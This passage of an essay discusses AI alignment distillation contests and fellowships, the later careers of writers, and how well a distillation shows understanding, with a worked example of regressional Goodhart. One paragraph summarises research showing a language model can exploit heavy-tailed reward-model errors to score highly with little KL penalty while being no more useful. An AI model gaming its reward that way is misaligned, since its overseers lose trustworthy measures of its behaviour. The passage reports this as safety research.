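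A programme of the FTX Future Fund originally funded the bounties. A later comment says that another source had taken over the funding, that prizes were being given out as entries came in, and that an update in January would give the results. Another reader then asked whether the results were out and seems to have had no reply. Without a list of winners, an employer would have to ask the centre to confirm an applicant's claim to have won.

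### AISafety.info's fellowships and hackathons

Rob Miles started AISafety.info, also called Stampy, an interactive collection of questions and answers about existential risk from AI. The project came closest to creating the paid job that Wentworth had described. Its *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing. Applicants had until 6 March 2023 to write or improve answers for the site. The organisers then chose people who wrote consistently good answers, gave other writers useful feedback and helped the project in other ways.

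The main way to apply for AISafety.info's second fellowship, which ran from July to October 2023, was a weekend write-a-thon. The best four entries won between $100 and $1,000, and one serious entry chosen at random won $200. The participant guide shows that the organisers valued collaboration highly. People could apply with a single article, or with none if they had helped others, and the form asked them to rank the people who had been most helpful and those they would most like to work with. Participants could use a language model to write a first draft if they disclosed this and took responsibility for its errors.

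These applicants did a sample of distillation work in front of the people who would hire them to do it, so a good performance was direct evidence of the ability the job required. The organisers also saw how applicants edited other people's work, which a finished post in a portfolio doesn't show. A good performance would be much weaker evidence that the same people could design an experiment.

*Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* reports that in October 2023, after both fellowships, the site had 280 answers live and hundreds more in draft. The team had received about $46,000 from a charity and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund to run the fellowships. A team member put traffic at about 20,000 unique visitors a month, with a proper launch still to come. One commenter read the introductory section as a complete newcomer might. It opened by saying that AI systems had grown increasingly capable,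 and the commenter asked what they were capable of. The team agreed that the section could use more text.

Two more events followed the write-a-thon. In *Join AISafety.info's Writing and Editing Hackathon*, Siao (2023) invited people to write and edit articles from 25 to 28 August for the same prizes. Participants did not need much technical knowledge, and good contributions would count in their favour if they applied for a later fellowship. In October, AISafety.info (2023) announced another distillation hackathon on similar terms. The project does not seem to have published the winners of either event or said whether any of them became fellows.

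No contest from 2024 to 2026 appears to have been as explicitly devoted to distillation as Berkeley's, though a small one would be easy to miss. The closest may be the Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship, which, judging by its name, supports writing about AI more generally. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a list of grants made through a charitable funding platform, records $60,000 for the fellowship in June 2025. *AISafety.com Hackathon 2026* (2026) invited volunteers to improve a different website, a hub of AI safety resources, and asked for designers, product managers and project managers.

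Distillation has also earned praise as part of a research project. *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024* describes how Magdalena Wache, a fellow, helped formalise a mathematical theory of causality between levels of abstraction. It credits her "strong distillation work" with making complex concepts more accessible while keeping the mathematics rigorous. A reviewer of that project could judge the new theory and its clear explanation together.

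### What the writers did next

Several of the Berkeley winners now work in alignment. Adam Khoja does technical and policy research at the Center for AI Safety, according to his author page on AI Frontiers, a site that publishes essays about AI. He has since worked on two papers whose subjects are far from selection theorems. He is listed on dblp as third of twelve authors on a 2024 paper about whether AI safety benchmarks really measure progress in safety, and he co-wrote with many others a 2025 paper that measures how far AI can automate remote work.

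Gabriel Wu, the runner-up in a distillation contest, became an alignment researcher at OpenAI. According to MATS, he had previously directed Harvard's AI safety student group and earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science there. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* lists him as a mentor, so he presumably now reads newcomers' applications.

Callum McDougall, then at Cambridge, won one of the $500 prizes and helped lead the practicum a few months later. According to his Effective Altruism Forum profile, *Callum McDougall*, he founded ARENA, a programme that teaches technical skills for alignment. He then spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team before moving to Google DeepMind. He is first author of the 2025 technical paper on Gemma Scope 2, a DeepMind interpretability project, according to a publication list kept by his colleague Conmy.

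Mark Xu, whom Wentworth gave as an example of an adjunct distiller, had already moved into research when Wentworth wrote his post. In December 2021, Xu published "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" with Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, one of the researchers whose thinking he had written up. The report is about how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, and much later work built on it. Xu's case fits Wentworth's idea that distilling for a researcher can lead to working with them.

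These careers show that somebody can write distillations early on and later do original research, but not that the writing helped. The winners were studying at Berkeley, Harvard and Cambridge, had technical ability and already cared enough about alignment to enter, so they might well have joined the field without a contest. The prize itself could also have helped their careers. The organiser used the results to recommend students, and other people asked for the winners' details, so even a lucky winner would have received some of the same invitations as a deserving one.

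Whether a post predicts a research career is a separate question, because the post could reveal ability that its writer would have had anyway. Testing this requires knowing what became of the entrants who did not win. Suppose that Khoja, Wu and McDougall are the only ones of the 17 cash winners who became alignment researchers. If 5 of the other 31 entrants also did, then 3 of the 8 future researchers won prizes, as did 14 of the 40 other entrants. The likelihood ratio of a prize would be about 1.1, making it almost worthless as evidence. If the same three winners became researchers but only 1 of the other 31 entrants did, the ratio would be about 2.4.

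Successful people are also easier to trace. A researcher at a large laboratory has an official biography and a list of publications, while a contest entrant who now writes software for a bank probably has no page that mentions alignment. Anyone who starts from the researchers and works backwards will never find that person. They will also miss most participants in the practicum and the hackathons, who have no public connection with those events.

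The Berkeley organiser's records, if they survive, would allow a fairer test. Somebody could look up all 48 entrants and see whether the judges' scores predicted who was doing research four years later, after accounting for what each had already studied. The sample would still be small. If 5 of the 17 winners and 5 of the 31 others had become researchers, the winners' rate would be nearly double, but a difference that size could easily arise by chance.

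## What a distillation shows about the writer's understanding

Reviewers rarely know what became of earlier distillers, but they can read the post in front of them and reason from it. The usual argument is short:

1. The post explains the idea correctly.
2. Nobody can explain the idea correctly without understanding it.
3. So the writer understands the idea.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But a reviewer may not be able to tell whether the explanation is correct, and some correct explanations require very little understanding. The argument also assumes that the writer worked out the explanation, but someone else may have supplied the hard parts.

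Here, understanding a result means being able to apply it to a case the source doesn't mention and to tell which changes to the assumptions would make it false, as well as being able to repeat it.

### Weak points in the argument

A reviewer who doesn't know the subject has to judge the writer's understanding by how clear the post seems, which is a poor guide. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, viewers of explainer videos seem particularly prone to overestimate how much they have understood. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), an essay in the philosophy of science, argues that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding, and that this may be true of scientists too.

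A post that looks correct is much stronger evidence of understanding to a specialist than to a non-specialist, because a specialist catches more mistakes. Suppose that 90% of writers who understand a paper can produce a post that looks correct to a non-specialist, and that 60% of those who don't understand it can too. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a non-specialist who began 50% confident that the writer understood the paper moves only to 60%. If a specialist would also pass 90% of the writers who understand the paper but only 15% of those who don't, the ratio is 6 and her estimate rises from 50% to 86%.

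Even a specialist can be misled if she checks the post only against its source, because a writer who copies a mistake from the source will pass her check.

The second premise fails most clearly for close paraphrase. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) distinguished paraphrase from explanation as schoolchildren talked through a biology text. If the text said that the septum divides the heart and a student said that it separates the heart, they counted this as paraphrase. If she added that the septum stops the blood on the two sides from mixing, they counted that as an explanation, because the sentences she had read did not contain it. A distiller can write much of a post by swapping words as in the first case, and every sentence will be correct.

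It is harder to see how much help the writer had. Wentworth advised would-be distillers to interview researchers about their work, and asking the source's author to check a draft is good practice. But if that author corrected three serious mistakes, the published post is partly evidence of the author's understanding. Acknowledgements show only some of the help a writer received. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas thank three people for feedback without describing what changed. One footnote is more useful because it credits one of the three, Eric Neyman, with first making a particular observation clear. A reviewer could reasonably want more footnotes like that one, including for help from a language model.

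### Ranking the features of a post

Some parts of a post are much harder than others to produce without understanding. The table lists six parts, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Feature | How someone might produce it without understanding |
|---|---|
| Accurate paraphrase | Keep the source's order and replace its words |
| New example | Borrow one from a textbook or another explainer |
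| Independent derivation | Copy a standard proof from elsewhere |
| Conditions under which the claim fails | List the source's own assumptions |
| Error found in the source | Repeat a correction from the comments |
| Extension, with a proof or a test | Get it from the source's author or another helper |

All the shortcuts in the table involve taking material from somewhere else, and they get harder further down because there is less to take. Thousands of people have published examples of regression to the mean, while a newly discovered error may appear only in the post. A reviewer should also discount suggestions for future work that the writer doesn't follow up, since anyone can propose applying a theorem to a new setting.

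The order is only approximate. Coming up with a new example that fits a difficult theorem can take more understanding than spotting a wrong sign in an equation. The source may also contain no errors, so a reviewer shouldn't penalize a writer for not finding one.

### A worked example: regressional Goodhart

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In 2017, Scott Garrabrant published a taxonomy of four ways this happens. In the regressional kind, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that push the score up.

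An option has a true value V and a measurement error X, and the reviewer, buyer or AI system sees only the proxy score U = V + X. If V and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an option with a score of 2 has an expected true value of 1.

A writer might paraphrase the idea as "When you choose options with high scores, you are partly choosing lucky ones, so expect the true value to be lower than the score." This is right, but she could produce it by replacing words in Garrabrant's sentences with synonyms, without understanding them. A paraphrase can sometimes reveal a misunderstanding, though. If she writes that an option that scores 2 has a true value of 1, she has confused an average with a certainty. The true value of such an option has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and about 8% of such options are worth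 less than 0.

A writer's new example might be a coach who times some runners once and signs the fastest. Suppose the runners' real speeds have a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 second. The share of a high score that reflects true value is the variance of V (real speed) divided by the variance of U (measured speed), or 4 ÷ (4 + 1). A runner who finished 5 seconds ahead of the average is therefore really about 4 seconds faster than average. To get this right, the writer has to see that the one half in the original case came from equal variances.

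A writer explaining one of the other categories in Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law might use the familiar example of a school that drills its pupils for a test, so that marks go up but learning doesn't. That example belongs in Garrabrant's adversarial category, because the teachers are gaming the measure. A reviewer who knows the taxonomy learns more about the writer's understanding from this mistake than from a page of correct paraphrase.

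#### Deriving the answer

The standard derivation works with probability densities. If the score is 2, then X = 2 − V, and the density of each possible value *v* is proportional to exp(−(*v*² + (2 − *v*)²)/2). Expanding the brackets gives

*v*² + (2 − *v*)² = 2(*v* − 1)² + 2

so the density is proportional to exp(−(*v* − 1)²). That is a normal curve centred on 1, with variance one half.

The result also follows without algebra. V and X have the same distribution and play the same part in the sum, so given that they add up to 2, they must have the same expected value. Those expected values also add up to 2, so each is 1.

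A writer may have copied the first derivation from a statistics textbook. The second is also short enough to copy, but a writer who found it herself knows that the result doesn't depend on the bell curve, a fact the algebra obscures. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends that scientists use formal modelling to uncover false impressions that they understand something. Working out a derivation does this for a distiller, because she can't write the next line until she knows why it follows.

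#### When the claim fails

The set-up assumes that V and X are independent, normal and equally spread out. A writer shows understanding by explaining which of these conditions the result needs, since listing all three only requires copying them from the first paragraph.

This result doesn't require the true value V and the error X to be independent. If they are correlated normal variables with equal spread, swapping them still changes nothing, so an option with a score of 2 still has an expected value of 1. Unequal spreads change the expected value. It falls to 0.4 if the errors are independent of true value and have a standard deviation of 2. Correlation also matters when the spreads differ. If the same errors have a correlation of −0.8 with true value, the expected value is about −0.67, which is worse than picking an option at random.

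*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the technical appendix to Kwa and Thomas's post, contains a subtler case in which the evaluator's errors average out to zero at every level of true value, but selecting hard for high scores still produces options that are worse than random ones. One commenter on the main post thought that some kind of dependence was normal. She wrote that a human expert can usually judge a research proposal fairly well, but that the expert's judgment would fail if a proposal contained superhumanly clever manipulation, and she didn't expect the effect to look anything like random noise.

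The bell curve matters too, although the symmetry argument seems to dispense with it. The argument works for any shape that V and X share. The trouble starts when the error has a heavier tail than the true value. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Take an error with density 2/(π(1 + *x*²)²). It has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, just like the normal error, but now and then it is enormous. If V is still normal and independent of the error, the expected true values come out as follows:

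| Score | With normal error | With heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the expected value peaks at a score of around 3 and then falls. A score of 10 could come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or from a true value of 0 and an error of 10. With normal errors, the first combination is billions of times as likely as the second. With the heavy-tailed error, the second is nearly 18,000 times as likely as the first, so an option that scores 10 is almost always an ordinary one with a very large error.

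The first row is a good test of a writer. At a score of 2, the heavy-tailed error does better, because an error that is occasionally huge has to be small most of the time to keep its standard deviation at 1, and this makes moderate scores more trustworthy. A writer who has absorbed only the slogan "heavy tails are bad" will expect the heavy-tailed error to do worse at every score.

The slogan is wrong in another way. If V and X have the *same* heavy-tailed distribution, an option that scores 10 still has an expected value of 5 by symmetry, but almost no such option is worth about 5. As Kwa and Thomas explain, a very high score is equally likely to come almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error.

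#### Finding an error

Garrabrant wrote that an option with a large proxy score will probably have both a large true value and a large error. He advised anyone facing only the regressional effect to pick the option with the highest score, which would still be better on average than the lower-scoring ones. Both statements are right for normal errors but wrong for the last column of the table, where an option with a score of 10 is worth less on average than one with a score of 3. A distiller in 2018 could hardly have found this gap just by rewording the source.

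*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects instead to counting the regressional type as Goodhart's law, which is supposed to be about statistical relationships that collapse. With normal distributions, the relationship between score and value still holds at high scores. The post suggests either dropping the regressional type or widening the definition to include it. The post is a commentary on someone else's, and its criticism comes from applying the definition strictly to one case. The objection is much weaker when the errors are heavy-tailed, because then the relationship does collapse.

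A reviewer has to check any error a distiller claims to have found. Beginners often misread a definition and think they have caught a mistake, and a confident false correction counts against the writer's understanding.

#### Where the explanation becomes research

Much of Kwa and Thomas's post could pass for a distillation. Thomas describes the vague idea of Goodhart's law he started with, explains the normal case with pictures, and credits the people he learned from. The post also includes exercises for the reader. The explanation turns into research when Kwa and Thomas ask which error distributions make hard selection useless. They answer with a proof in the appendix, and they had not seen the results elsewhere in the literature.

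Suppose an option's score is its true value V plus an independent error X, and only options that score at least *t* are selected. As *t* grows without limit, the expected value of the selected options can approach the plain average of V, the same as with no selection. This is called catastrophic Goodhart. It happens if V has a finite mean, X is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed), and the tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor, meaning that *t*ᵖ P(V > *t*) ÷ P(X > *t*) goes to zero for some *p* greater than 1.

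The appendix also proves a result in the other direction. If V has a finite mean but no upper limit, and the tail of X is light enough that P(X > *t* + 1) ÷ P(X > *t*) goes to zero, as it does for a normal error, the expected value of the selected options grows without bound. This result generalises a consequence of a lemma that other researchers had already published, while the appendix's other theorem is new.

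*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) moved further from the original source. Developers often train language models to score highly on a reward model, which is trained to predict human judgements. To keep the language model from exploiting the reward model's errors, they penalise it for drifting from its starting behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. If the trained model produces outputs with reward above some very high level *t* about *c*/*t* of the time, its average reward rises by roughly *c*. As *t* grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero, because such extreme rewards were not especially rare to begin with. The model can therefore get a very high average reward with almost no penalty, while being no more useful than before.

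They then used real reward models to score 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They also scored 16,000 sequences that a language model had generated. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. The researchers take this as a sign that the errors are probably light-tailed too. But they note that their guarantees of a good outcome require error and value to be independent, which does not seem to be the case in practice.

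That paper isn't a distillation, and readers can see that its authors understand regressional Goodhart without relying on the first premise of the argument. Someone who works out the table above today, with the paper open beside her, is distilling, whereas the same work in 2018 would have been an extension. She could understand the material equally well in either case, but in 2018 she would have had no paper to copy from. This is why extensions come last in the ranking, and why novelty can matter even to a reviewer who only wants to know whether the writer understands the source.

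### What explaining does for the writer

Three lines of psychological research bear on what happens when people explain things. They mostly measure the effect on the person explaining.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes Rozenblit and Keil's study of how well people judge their own understanding. They first taught participants to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation. After that they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again on the original scale.

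Participants rated their own understanding lower after explaining than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This overestimation is called the illusion of explanatory depth. Keil (2003) summarized it in *Folkscience*, writing that people understand how the world works in far less detail than they think.

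Psychologists disagree about why the ratings fall. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may first answer an easier question, such as whether they know how to use a zipper, and switch to the harder one only when they have to explain its parts. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one phenomenon also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand an unrelated one. The ratings may therefore fall partly because people become less confident in general, rather than because they discover a specific gap.

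In either case, a newcomer who has tried to explain a paper should be less overconfident about it than one who has only read it. The effect may be weaker for distillers than for Rozenblit and Keil's participants, who wrote their explanations before they saw the expert's. A distiller usually has the source open and can fill gaps from it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know things they could easily look up.

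#### Explaining to oneself

Chi and colleagues asked 14 students aged 13 and 14 to read 101 sentences about the circulation of the blood and explain each one aloud. A control group of 10 students read the passage twice. Both groups answered questions before and after. The students who explained improved by 32 percentage points and the control group by 22. On the hardest questions, which required students to work out things the passage didn't state, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points.

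The comparison has a serious weakness. The researchers had the control group read the text twice so that both groups would spend about the same time, but the students who explained took 2 hours 5 minutes on average and the control group took 1 hour 6 minutes. The experimenter also asked the students who explained directly what 22 parts of the system were for. Some of their extra learning probably came from the extra hour and from these questions. A distiller also spends far longer on a paper than an ordinary reader does, so she gets the benefit of the extra time as well as the benefit of explaining.

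The students' explanations were often wrong. The four who explained the most averaged 87 explanations each, of which 61 were correct, yet all four ended up with an accurate picture of the circulation. A writer may likewise learn a great deal from writing a distillation whose first draft has several mistakes. The benefit also didn't depend much on ability. Chi and colleagues found that, within the explaining group, the five students with the highest school achievement scores and the five with the lowest both gained about 30 points.

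#### Preparing to teach

Fiorella and Mayer (2014), in *Role of expectations and explanations in learning by teaching*, separated the effect of expecting to teach from the effect of teaching. Participants studied a lesson on the Doppler effect, the change in pitch when a source of sound moves past. In the first experiment, some people studied for a test and others prepared to give a lecture on video, but nobody gave one before taking the test. Those who prepared to teach scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on an immediate comprehension test. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average member of that group at about the 71st percentile of the other group.

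In the second experiment, some participants recorded a lecture while others got extra time to study, and those who lectured did better on a delayed test. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning by Teaching and Teaching Expectancy* (2013), Fiorella's master's thesis, used a similar design with a delay of one week. In the pair's earlier experiments, people who had only prepared to teach had an advantage on an immediate test but not on a delayed one. Tech & Learning's *When Students Prepare to Teach, They Learn Better. Here's Why* reports that Guerrero and Wiley have since found a benefit from preparation alone in a larger sample of more than 400 students across two experiments.

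A newcomer who intends to publish a distillation should therefore read the source better than one who doesn't, and may remember it for longer after writing the post. How she writes it may also affect how much she learns. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which Koh and colleagues asked 124 students to study the Doppler effect so that they could teach it without notes. The researchers suspected that teaching helps mainly because it forces people to recall the material. If they are right, a distiller will learn more by drafting from memory than by working through the paper paragraph by paragraph.

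### What a reader can infer

The experiments give good reasons to write distillations, but weaker grounds for judging a writer's understanding from one. When a researcher tells students to explain something and they learn more, the explaining is the likely cause. A reviewer has to reason in the other direction, from a finished explanation to what the writer knows. If an exercise helps strong and weak students equally, it is worth recommending to both, but a reviewer can't tell how strong a student is from the fact that she did it.

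An earlier experiment that Chi and colleagues describe is closer to the reviewer's problem. Eight university students talked through three worked examples in physics, explaining as much or as little as they liked. The four who later solved more problems averaged 82% correct and had offered 15.3 explanations per example. The other four averaged 46% and had offered 2.8. Because nobody told the students to explain, those who explained more may already have been more able or motivated, so the experiment is poor evidence that explaining causes learning. This matters less to a reviewer, who needs only a sign of understanding. But with eight students, the result is suggestive at best.

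In the circulation study, the passage stated the purpose of 11 parts of the circulatory system and left readers to work out the purpose of 11 others. The four students who explained the most and four who explained much less were equally good at giving the stated purposes. For the unstated ones, the first group got 10.5 out of 11 right on average and the second group 7.8. The groups were tiny and the subject wasn't alignment, but the pattern supports putting paraphrase at the bottom of the ranking, because repeating the stated purposes didn't distinguish the two groups.

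A published post also gives little sign of how its writer came to understand the paper. One person may have understood it on a first reading and written the post in a weekend, while another may have needed three months, twenty drafts and a friend's help. Both may now understand the paper equally well, and their posts may be identical. The difference doesn't matter to a reviewer who wants someone to explain that paper to new colleagues. But MATS mentors look for people who learn quickly, and they can't tell from the post alone whether its writer does.

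An evaluator can find out more by asking a question that the post doesn't answer, as Rozenblit and Keil did after their participants had finished explaining. A candidate who has written about regressional Goodhart could be asked for the expected value of an option with a score of 2 when the error has twice the standard deviation of the true value. If she answers 0.4 and can explain why, she probably did more than reword her source.

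## What a distillation shows about the writer's ability to communicate

A writer can understand a paper and still explain it badly. The judges of the Berkeley contest marked depth of understanding and accessibility separately. Reviewers can judge communication more easily than understanding in one respect, because the post is a sample of how the writer communicates, whereas they have to infer what the writer understood. But they see only the finished post, and they are often not its intended readers.

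### Three days on a short derivation

One distiller recorded how they spent their time on *Deriving Conditional Expected Utility from Pareto-Efficient Decisions*. The post explains a result of Wentworth's about agents, meaning people or machines that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. An agent is Pareto-efficient if it never makes a decision that some alternative would have beaten in every possible world. The result is that such an agent acts as if it were calculating each action's average payoff, given what it has observed.

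The post opens with an excellent poker player who has never studied probability but uses conditional expectations without knowing it. When she considers what to do if her opponent raises, she thinks only about the situations in which he would raise, and weighs each by how likely it seems.

In notes on the process, the writer estimated that the distillation took about three days, including two to three hours to understand the original mathematics. Wentworth also spent perhaps two hours on drafts and conversations. The writer still thought the post used far too many words on a fairly obvious point.

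Most of the effort therefore seems to go into explaining, though this is one person's estimate about one post. The writer evidently found the mathematics easy, and someone who first had to learn what a conditional expectation is might need a week before starting to write. Understanding a result also takes more than following the mathematics. The writer finished unsure whether Wentworth saw something deeper in the result, so some of the remaining time probably went into working out why it mattered. Even so, a muddled post doesn't prove that its writer was confused about the source, since she may have understood it in an afternoon and given up on the explanation after a day.

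The writer also concluded that Wentworth was a poor choice of source because he already explains himself better than most alignment researchers. Paul Christiano's blog posts, which the writer called famously opaque, seemed a better target, as did ideas that researchers are too busy to write down. A clear post is more impressive when its source is opaque, so a reviewer should check how clear the source is before crediting the writer for clarity.

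### The parts of the skill

A reviewer who compares a distillation with its source can see whom the writer wrote for, how they handled missing steps, how they ordered the ideas, which examples and figures they chose, and what they cut.

The poker player in the post knows no probability, but the post soon uses summation signs and mentions coherence theorems. It is really written for people who are comfortable with notation and want to know what the result means. That is a reasonable choice, though a beginner attracted by the poker game will get stuck within a page.

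The central step uses the example of a person in Berkeley who likes Korean food and chooses restaurants from online reviews. The writer imagines a lookup table in which each row pairs a possible set of reviews with a choice. In one row, Kimchi Garden has 4.3 stars, Great China has 4.4, and the person eats at Kimchi Garden. Suppose, with invented figures, that worlds with a total weight of 0.04 would produce these reviews. In worlds with 0.03 of that weight, a meal is worth 8 at Kimchi Garden and 6 at Great China. In the rest, the meals are worth 5 and 9. Choosing Kimchi Garden adds 0.03 × 8 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.29 to the total, and choosing Great China adds 0.27. Worlds with different reviews add the same amount whatever this row contains, so the person can ignore them. Dividing by 0.04 gives 7.25 and 6.75, the expected values given the reviews.

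A writer who skips from the overall total to the conditional values leaves the reader to work out the steps in between. One commenter on Wentworth's call for distillers complained that about 90% of a typical written proof is obvious, and that nothing marks the 10% that makes the proof work.

The order also helps, because readers follow the poker player's reasoning before they meet the term "Pareto-efficient", and they see one decision before they see several. Like a figure, the lookup table makes it clear that each row is a separate choice. In a later example, an agent picks the highest-rated restaurants on one website and the lowest-rated on another. Someone who always chose low ratings might like bad food, but with enough contradictory choices, no preference about the restaurants themselves can explain the behaviour. The example shows why the claim is more informative about an agent that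 makes many decisions.

The writer's skill at cutting is harder to judge. The writer thought the post was too long, but one sentence arguably needed more detail. It says that a Pareto-efficient agent always maximises some weighted sum of its payoffs across worlds, and it leaves out a condition. Suppose there are two worlds and three actions. A pays 3 in the first world and 0 in the second, B pays 0 and 3, and C pays 1 in both. A and B each do worse than C in one world, so C is efficient. But for any weights that add up to 1, either A or B has a weighted sum of at least 1.5, while C has 1. The result holds if the agent can also choose between A and B by tossing a coin, because that pays 1.5 on average in each world and C is then no longer efficient. Most readers won't notice that the condition is missing, but a mathematician might stop at that sentence.

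### One sentence for two readers

A specialist could state the whole result like this: "A Pareto-efficient policy maximises expected utility conditional on its observations, for some prior over possible worlds." An economics student needs something different:

> We can treat each possible world as a person, and the agent's payoff in that world as that person's welfare. A Pareto-efficient plan then maximises some weighted sum of welfare, provided the agent can also choose lotteries between plans. If we scale the weights to add up to 1, we can read them as probabilities. Once the agent has seen a signal, its choice matters only in the worlds that produce that signal. It therefore maximises the weighted sum over those worlds, and dividing by their total weight gives a conditional expectation.

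Here is the same sentence for someone who avoids mathematics:

> You see dark clouds and wonder whether to take an umbrella. You think only about days that start like this one, because what you would do under a blue sky doesn't matter now. On some days you would get soaked without the umbrella, and on others you would carry it for nothing. If no other plan would serve you better both when it rains and when it stays dry, you are acting as if you had put a number on the chance of rain given dark clouds, even if you never think about chances.

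Both versions are about five times as long as the original. The economics student already knows the theorem about weighted sums, so her version can rely on it and mention the lotteries in half a sentence. The umbrella version leaves out the weights and the lotteries, and nobody could reconstruct the proof from it. The student would want to know where its chance of rain came from, while the reader it was written for would give up on the student's version at "weighted sum". A reviewer who works in alignment is unlike either reader and has to imagine how each would respond to the text.

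### Why writers misjudge clarity

Writers have the same difficulty, because people find it hard to set aside what they know when they estimate what others will understand. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. The best-known demonstration is in Newton's 1990 Stanford dissertation, *The rocky road from actions to intentions*. Each tapper chose one of 25 familiar songs and tapped out its rhythm for a listener, who tried to name it. According to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, the tappers predicted that listeners would succeed half the time. The listeners named 3 songs out of 120, or 2.5%, because they heard only the taps and not the tune the tappers had in their heads.

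A draft carries far more information than a tapped rhythm, so we shouldn't expect writers to be wrong by a factor of twenty. A prediction of 50% might also just mean that the person had no idea. *Auditory hindsight bias* (Bernstein, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) checked that possibility with muffled recordings. Students identified 19% of the words they hadn't first heard clearly. For words they had heard clearly, they estimated that 54% of their peers would identify the muffled version. For whole sentences, the figures were 5.5% and 57%. When the researchers made the words easier, listeners identified 49% and the estimates rose to 78%, which suggests that people weren't simply guessing 50%.

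Warning people about the bias did not help. Seven students who had read about it and been asked to avoid it still estimated a 48% success rate for words that only 9% of attempts got right. That group was tiny, and some effects in this literature have turned out smaller under closer study. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran seven large experiments on a related effect, in how adults reason about other people's false beliefs, and found it less than half as large as first reported. The effect was still in the same direction, and a distiller who has spent three days on a derivation can't rely on good intentions to notice what she left out. A newcomer has one advantage over the source's author, because she was confused more recently. She will keep more of that advantage if she writes down what puzzles her as she reads.

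### Testing a draft on a reader

As a remedy, a commenter on Wentworth's post proposed testing drafts much as software designers test their products. The writer watches someone in the target audience read the draft and think out loud, either in person or on a video call. The commenter strongly suspected that this was an easy improvement that few writers had tried.

A reader who already knows the material is a poor test of whether a draft is clear. Wentworth, who saw drafts of the Pareto-efficiency post, could catch mistakes in the mathematics but already understood the ideas. A test reader also stops being useful once the writer has explained the difficult passage to them, so the next draft needs a new reader.

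*Lifting the curse of knowing* (Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence for the idea. In the study, 142 students read stories in which a man leaves a friend an ambiguous voicemail, for example about a dance class. The students knew whether he had enjoyed the class, and therefore whether he was being sarcastic, but the friend did not. The students rated how the friend would take the message, from 1 (sincere) to 7 (sarcastic), and then rated it again. Between the two ratings, one group learned how accurate their first rating had been, another read how the friend had reacted, and a control group read something irrelevant.

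| Group | Second rating, sarcastic message | Second rating, sincere message |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 3.75 | 3.11 |
| Told how accurate they were | 1.79 | 1.37 |
| Read the friend's reaction | 1.43 | 1.43 |

The friend had no reason to hear sarcasm in either case, so any gap between the columns comes from the students' private knowledge. The gap disappeared only for students who had read the friend's reaction, but they had just seen the answer for that story. On the first ratings of the sarcastic messages, where only feedback from earlier stories could help, the students who had been told how accurate they were did better, averaging 2.68 against 3.91. Watching a reader should therefore help a writer repair the current draft, but it may not make her much better at predicting where the next one will fail.

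A reviewer can ask an applicant where test readers got stuck and what she changed as a result. Someone who has tested her draft on readers will have specific answers, which reveal more about how she works than the polished text does.

### What forum votes measure

A writer learns much less from votes. Another commenter on Wentworth's post suggested paying distillers according to their score on the Alignment Forum, with set amounts at 10, 25 and 50 points. This would only partly reward clarity, because a score also depends on audience size and the writer's reputation. Suppose each vote counts for one point. If 3,000 people open a post about a popular topic and 2% vote for it, it gets 60 points. If 150 people open an explanation of infra-Bayesianism and 20% vote for it, it gets 30, even though its readers were ten times as likely to vote for it.

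Readers can also overestimate how well they have understood a post, as viewers do with explainer videos. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* describes an experiment where Mandarin speakers talked to Americans who knew no Chinese. The speakers overestimated how much the Americans understood, even when told about the language barrier, and the Americans believed they had grasped the speakers' intentions much better than they had. A vote from a satisfied reader shows that a post felt clear, and a researcher who already knows the result may vote for a post that no newcomer could follow. Comments are more useful to a reviewer, because a reader who correctly applies the idea to a new case in the comments has probably learned it from the post.

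### Writing up one's own research

Researchers need the same skill for their own work. In his 2025 guides, Nanda divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up the findings. He calls the last phase distillation too, although the researcher is explaining their own new result. He advises compressing the work into a few claims, because readers won't take away more, and warns that they will understand less than the writer thinks. He recommends starting the write-up a month before a conference deadline, because writing often exposes gaps in the argument and missing experiments. His advice draws on supervising more than 20 papers, and he presents it as opinionated.

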